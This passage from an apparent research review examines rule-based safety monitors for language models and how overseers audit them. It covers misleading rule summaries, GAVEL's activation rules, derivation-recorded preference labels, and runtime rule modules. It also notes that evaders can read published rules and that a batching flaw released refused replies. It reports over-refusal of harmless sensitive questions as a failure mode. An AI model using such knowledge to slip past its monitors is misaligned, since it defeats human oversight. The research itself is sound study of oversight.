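| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
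| Summary | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Only 41 students took part in this stage, about ten per group, so the difference between 70% and 88% means little, but the difference between 9.1% and 70% is too large to put down to chance. The students' written reasons suggest that they based their decisions mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules. A warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent this.

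The summaries could leave out race and gender because other facts in the records carried much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a summary with 100% fidelity can mislead in this way. The fairwashing experiments showed that a company can find such summaries, and this experiment shows that they mislead readers with some legal training. A company might also mislead people by accident, for instance by deleting the race column for privacy reasons before it extracts the rules.

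The remaining six students could explore the model by asking for different summaries, such as one that divides defendants by race. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that this remedy works, but an auditor of a content filter could easily make a similar request, such as asking for separate rules for each dialect.

The amount of detail in an explanation can also affect trust. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, who found that very detailed explanations led people to rely on the system too much. With short explanations or none, people did not rely on it too much, but they trusted it less.

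### A workable size

People in these experiments could use about ten short rules on simple tasks. The largest rule sets that Lage and colleagues used to test length had ten lines, and the largest trees that Piltaver and colleagues tested had eleven leaves, each of which is one rule. Larger sizes made people slower but did not significantly reduce their accuracy, so the limit may be higher. For comparison, GELPE's shorter summary of a YouTube spam classifier had 32 rules.

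People usually find smaller models easier to understand and use. Over 90% of Piltaver's respondents found a tree with four leaves clearer than one with ten. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 undergraduates applied one method's compact rules in less than half the time they needed for rules from RIPPER or CBA. Researchers disagree about what an older study by Allahyari and Lavesson shows. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) cites it as evidence that people find larger models more interpretable, while Piltaver and colleagues cite it as evidence of the opposite.

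A short summary may not be enough for an audit. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to find unusual cases in a tree, and the participants had to read most of the tree to find them. A summary cut to four rules may no longer contain the unusual case. None of these studies measured how the number of rules affects an auditor's chance of finding a fault.

### Tests with professionals

No published experiment appears to have had moderators, auditors or AI safety staff use a rule summary to oversee a safety classifier, although one may exist. *Beyond Accuracy: An Explainability-Driven Analysis of Harmful Content Detection* (2026) mentions interfaces that explain automated decisions to human moderators, but says research on explanations for harmful-content moderation is scarce.

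*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) surveyed finance and risk professionals and AI researchers. Between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected a prediction about loans or fraud, which is easier than applying a whole rule set. Finance and risk respondents chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers chose point-based forms, which resemble scorecards, in 72%. A developer's safety team may therefore pick a format that suits its own engineers better than it suits the auditor.

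*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) is closer to moderation, but its participants were users who reported illegal content with an AI assistant's help. One version of the assistant used "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against possible answers instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, this version improved people's decisions but did not reliably improve the reasons they gave. For one type of error, called "out-of-scope", nearly everyone sent the report to the wrong place whichever version they used.

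Researchers could plant a fault in a filter, as Sovrano planted behaviours in language models, and ask professional overseers to find it. Half of the overseers would get a rule summary and the other half could only query the filter, all with the same time limit. The researchers could then count how many in each group found the fault, and ask all of them whether they would approve the filter.

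## Safety monitors that run on explicit rules

A developer can write rules and use them to make decisions, instead of using rules to summarise a classifier. An overseer then reads the same rules that the system runs, so nobody has to measure how well the rules imitate a classifier.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She points out that a summary that matched a black-box model on every input could replace the model. A summary that people read alongside the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its readers don't know where. If the rules match the filter on 90% of messages, a user whose message the filter blocked can't tell whether the rules explain that verdict. Even a surrogate that agrees with the model on every test example may use different features,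 as the VPN tree did. An engineer who finds a fault also has two models to debug instead of one.

This argument would be weak if readable models were much less accurate, but Rudin holds that they usually aren't when the data is a table with meaningful columns. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had about the same error rates as COMPAS in Florida. She explains that when data is limited, many different models are often almost equally accurate. The larger and more varied this group of models, called the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular task.

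Readable models can end up more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, changing the algorithm on a fixed data set altered performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the models helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An auditor of a safety classifier could easily ask for such a report, and the developer would then have to build a rule-based filter and publish its error rates beside those of the guard model.

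### Shields with readable features

Explicit rules can work well in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. A program called a shield blocks the agent's unsafe actions. Shields are usually huge lookup tables, but *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) presents them as layers of small decision trees.

The developer first supplies a model of the environment, with its possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each outcome. Software then calculates how risky each action is:

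risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over the states s′ that could follow action a in state s, and h is the number of steps to look ahead. The risk of a state is the lowest probability of an accident that any course of action from that state could achieve. The shield allows an action if its risk is at or below a chosen limit. In one grid world with a limit of 7.5%, it blocked a move that had about an 8% probability of leading to a hole.

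Suppose a car is 4 metres from an obstacle and the driver asks why it isn't allowed to keep its speed. The first tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that only some actions are safe, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second tree allows only braking, because the distance is below 5 metres. A third tree shows that if the car kept its speed, it would be 2 metres away after one step and would then hit the obstacle even if it braked.

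In the largest highway test, the lookup table had 232,216 entries and a single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. The first-layer tree had 57 nodes, and the second-layer trees averaged 45. The first-layer tree puts every state in the same category as the risk calculation, so its fidelity is 100%. However, it has 29 branches, about three times as many rules as readers handled in the experiments described earlier, although a reader checking one decision has to follow only one branch. Rieder and colleagues judged the trees by their size and have not tested them on users.

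Exact trees are possible here because distance, speed and lane are already variables in the developer's model. The safety guarantee also depends on that model. If a real car brakes more slowly than the modelled one, a decision can cause a crash even though the trees represent it correctly.

### Why text is a harder case

A message has no such variables. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept that neural networks currently have an advantage on raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. They recommend rule lists for fairly clean tabular data. For text, they suggest neural networks whose parts each represent one concept.

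Rudin's example for images is a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head. The network uses these comparisons to reach its answer, rather than adding them afterwards as an explanation. But it has also learned what counts as similar, and people can't tell what that is by looking at the pictures.

The review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that readable models can't adequately model many real problems. It also cites an argument that doctors should use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. A company could use the same reasoning to choose an opaque filter for nerve agent requests if the readable version missed more of them.

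*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) agrees with Rudin. It accepts that explanations added after training can succeed, but argues that nothing guarantees they will, because ordinary training doesn't tie any readable variables to a model's predictions.

### GAVEL

A compromise is to let a neural network recognise simple concepts and let written rules combine them. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) does this with 23 "cognitive elements", which describe what a language model is doing or discussing as it writes. The elements include instructions to the user ("click", "send"), tasks ("create content"), behaviours ("threaten", "masquerade as human") and topics ("taxation").

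To build the detector for threats, the researchers first had GPT-4.1 write a few hundred threatening sentences. They then instructed the language model they wanted to monitor to revise each sentence while thinking about making threats, and recorded that model's activations. They did the same for the other elements and trained one small neural network on all the recordings. For each new token, the network estimates the probability that each of the 23 elements is present.

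The rule for tax scams is "Threaten AND Taxation". GAVEL treats an element as present if the detector finds it at any token within a window, which in most of the experiments was the whole conversation. It can also score a rule by taking the geometric mean of its elements' probabilities. If "Threaten" has a probability of 0.9 and "Taxation" has 0.1, the score is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so strong evidence for one element can't make up for the absence of the other.

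An overseer can find some faults just by reading such rules, whereas the same faults would not be visible in the weights of an ordinary classifier. The rule for election propaganda combines "create content" and "electoral politics", so it would also cover a neutral article about an election. If the window covers the whole conversation, the tax rule would apply to someone who asks for a villain's threatening speech and later asks for help with a tax form.

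Rozenfeld and colleagues hope that organisations will share rules like these, as security teams already share rules for detecting malicious software. People who want to evade the rules can also read them to learn what they detect.

### How well GAVEL detected misuse

The researchers tested nine categories of misuse, including phishing, racism and romance scams. Each category had 100 test conversations with misuse and 500 harmless ones on related topics. The table gives averages for GAVEL and two alternatives, one of which is a plain activation classifier that learns the nine categories directly. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen misuse conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

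| | GAVEL | Activation classifier | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | Near 0% | 7% | 3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations allowed. The figures therefore imply that GAVEL and the activation classifier both caught slightly more than 90% of the misuse. GAVEL did better almost entirely because it raised fewer false alarms. The classifier's worst category was phishing, where it flagged 35% of the harmless conversations. But the researchers trained the classifier only on examples of misuse. A classifier also trained on harmless conversations might have done better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using rules.

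GPT-4.1 wrote all the test conversations and the sentences used to train the detectors, so the results may depend partly on that model's style. On 1,000 conversations from two outside collections, GAVEL flagged 0.8% of those from DialogSum and 8.8% of those from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with an assistant. If 10 of 10,000 such conversations were scams and GAVEL caught all ten, at the 8.8% rate it would also flag about 880 harmless ones, and only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

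Oddly, ordinary conversations caused more false alarms than harmless ones chosen to resemble misuse. The two figures may measure different things, since any of the nine rules can flag an ordinary conversation, while the other test seems to apply one rule per category. Another experiment in the paper found 9% false alarms for racism and 14% for online shopping scams, two categories where the main results show almost none.

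GAVEL's detectors were trained on English sentences, but in four categories GAVEL caught 95% to 97% of misuse in Spanish and 86% to 98% in Mandarin. This suggests that the detectors respond to more than particular English words.

### Learned detectors under readable rules

The rule "Threaten AND Taxation" is readable, but "threaten" is the output of a neural network, and nobody can read how it decides what a threat is. J-Miner's standalone rules had the same weakness, because a text model often got their variables wrong. Instead of checking whether the rules match the classifier, an overseer now has to check whether each detector detects what its name says.

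Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, show that correct rules don't guarantee correct verdicts. Their system labels the better of two replies to a prompt so that developers can train a language model on the labels; it doesn't monitor conversations. A language model first fills in a topic and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as "asks for actionable steps". Eight written rules then turn these into a verdict on each reply, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which reply is better. The system stores every attribute and rule, so anyone can recompute the label without running the language model again.

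A logic solver proved that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same reply. The researchers also checked all 5,120 possible combinations of topic and attributes (10 × 2⁹) and found 476 that no rule covers. The system gives no verdict for these. They could reproduce all 465 labels in their training data from the stored records.

None of this helps if an attribute is wrong. Suppose a student asks why armies used chlorine gas in the First World War. The topic is sensitive, but the question is historical and doesn't ask how to do anything. If the language model wrongly marks it as a request for actionable steps, the same eight rules reverse the preference:

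| Attribute | Verdict on an answer | Verdict on a refusal | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steps requested | Helpful compliance | Unjustified refusal | Answer |
| Steps requested | Harmful compliance | Justified refusal | Refusal |

Both rows are valid derivations, and only someone who reads the question can tell which is right. Mistakes like this could be common. When Lyu and Rahmani replaced the language model with two others, 46 and 40 of the 465 labels were reversed. This shows that many labels depend on which model fills in the attributes, but not which labels were right.

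### Testing one predicate at a time

Splitting a decision into predicates may still help, because people can test each one separately. People can also agree more easily on whether a conversation is about taxation than on whether it is harmful. A better detector for one predicate could also improve every rule that uses it, and four of GAVEL's nine rules use "create content".

Lyu and Rahmani compared the language model's answers for six of their attributes with the majority or most common answer of six people on 200 prompts. The model was right about fictional framing on all 191 prompts where it could be scored. For "asks for actionable steps", it was right on 139 of 182, and all 43 errors were false alarms. An auditor can predict from this that the rules will favour refusing some harmless questions on sensitive topics, because the model will mistake them for requests for instructions. The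 auditor could not have identified which attribute needed repair from an overall accuracy figure for the final labels.

In the test, the language model also failed to fill in the attributes for eight prompts, either refusing or offering emotional support instead. All eight were among the 22 prompts that the researchers had marked as harmful and concerning self-harm, so the predicates were missing for over a third of a group where they matter most. The four attributes that describe replies haven't been tested this way, and Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that they haven't studied whether the records help human auditors find errors.

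Predicates that pass separate tests can also fail together. Suppose GAVEL's detectors wrongly detect a threat in 4% of harmless conversations and taxation in 5%. If these errors were independent, both would occur in only 0.2% of conversations. But tax authorities often write about penalties and deadlines, so the threat detector might fire in 30% of harmless conversations about tax. The tax rule would then flag nearly a third of them, even though the "threaten" predicate had looked reliable on general conversations. An auditor should therefore test each predicate on messages that already satisfy the rest of the rule.

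### Rules that operators can switch off

*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that applies rules to a language model's activations while the model serves many users. Some of the rules use features from a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, a similar tool. One set of six rules uses only 15 of a transcoder's 163,840 features. Four of these rules concern categories of harm, and two requests for the text of books and songs.

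Each rule can only refuse a request or stop a reply, and no rule can cancel another, so an operator can switch one off without changing what the others block. In these tests, the software held each reply until it was complete, so one run with refusals disabled was enough to determine what any combination of rules would have released. Used alone, the transcoder's cybercrime rule cut the share of cybercrime prompts that produced harmful replies from 46.5% to 1.0%, but raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 0.8% to 2.7%. The rule for books raised such refusals by 7 percentage points, and an operator who doesn't need it can leave it off.

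The table shows how often each of the transcoder's four harm rules, and one sparse autoencoder rule from another model, fired on different kinds of prompt.

| Rule | Prompts in its own category | Most affected other category | Safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 58% | Cybercrime, 5% | 3% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | Illegal activity, 27% | 2% |
| Illegal activity | 52% | Cybercrime, 36% | 3% |
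| Misinformation | 61% | Other harm, 19% | 1% |
| Illegal activity (sparse autoencoder) | 33% | Chemical and biological, 37% | 4% |

The last rule fired more often on chemical and biological prompts than on prompts in the category it is named after. Some overlap is natural, since making a chemical weapon is illegal, but an overseer who relied on the name would misjudge what the rule blocks. After a test like this, the operator could rename the rule, adjust it or switch it off.

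For each refusal, the software records the rule responsible, its score and threshold, and the point in the reply where the rule fired. This record shows which rule to investigate, but not why the feature was active.

Explicit rules can also fail because the software doesn't apply them as written. A server processes many requests together and moves them around as others finish. Zhang and colleagues removed the two mechanisms that keep each request's evidence separate, but left the detectors and rules unchanged. In a run of 1,704 requests, the system then released 878 replies that it would otherwise have refused. One of their policies also checks its rules only once, after 64 tokens, so shorter replies are never checked. The operator must decide in advance whether to release or refuse those replies, and an auditor who reads only the rules would not know which the operator chose.
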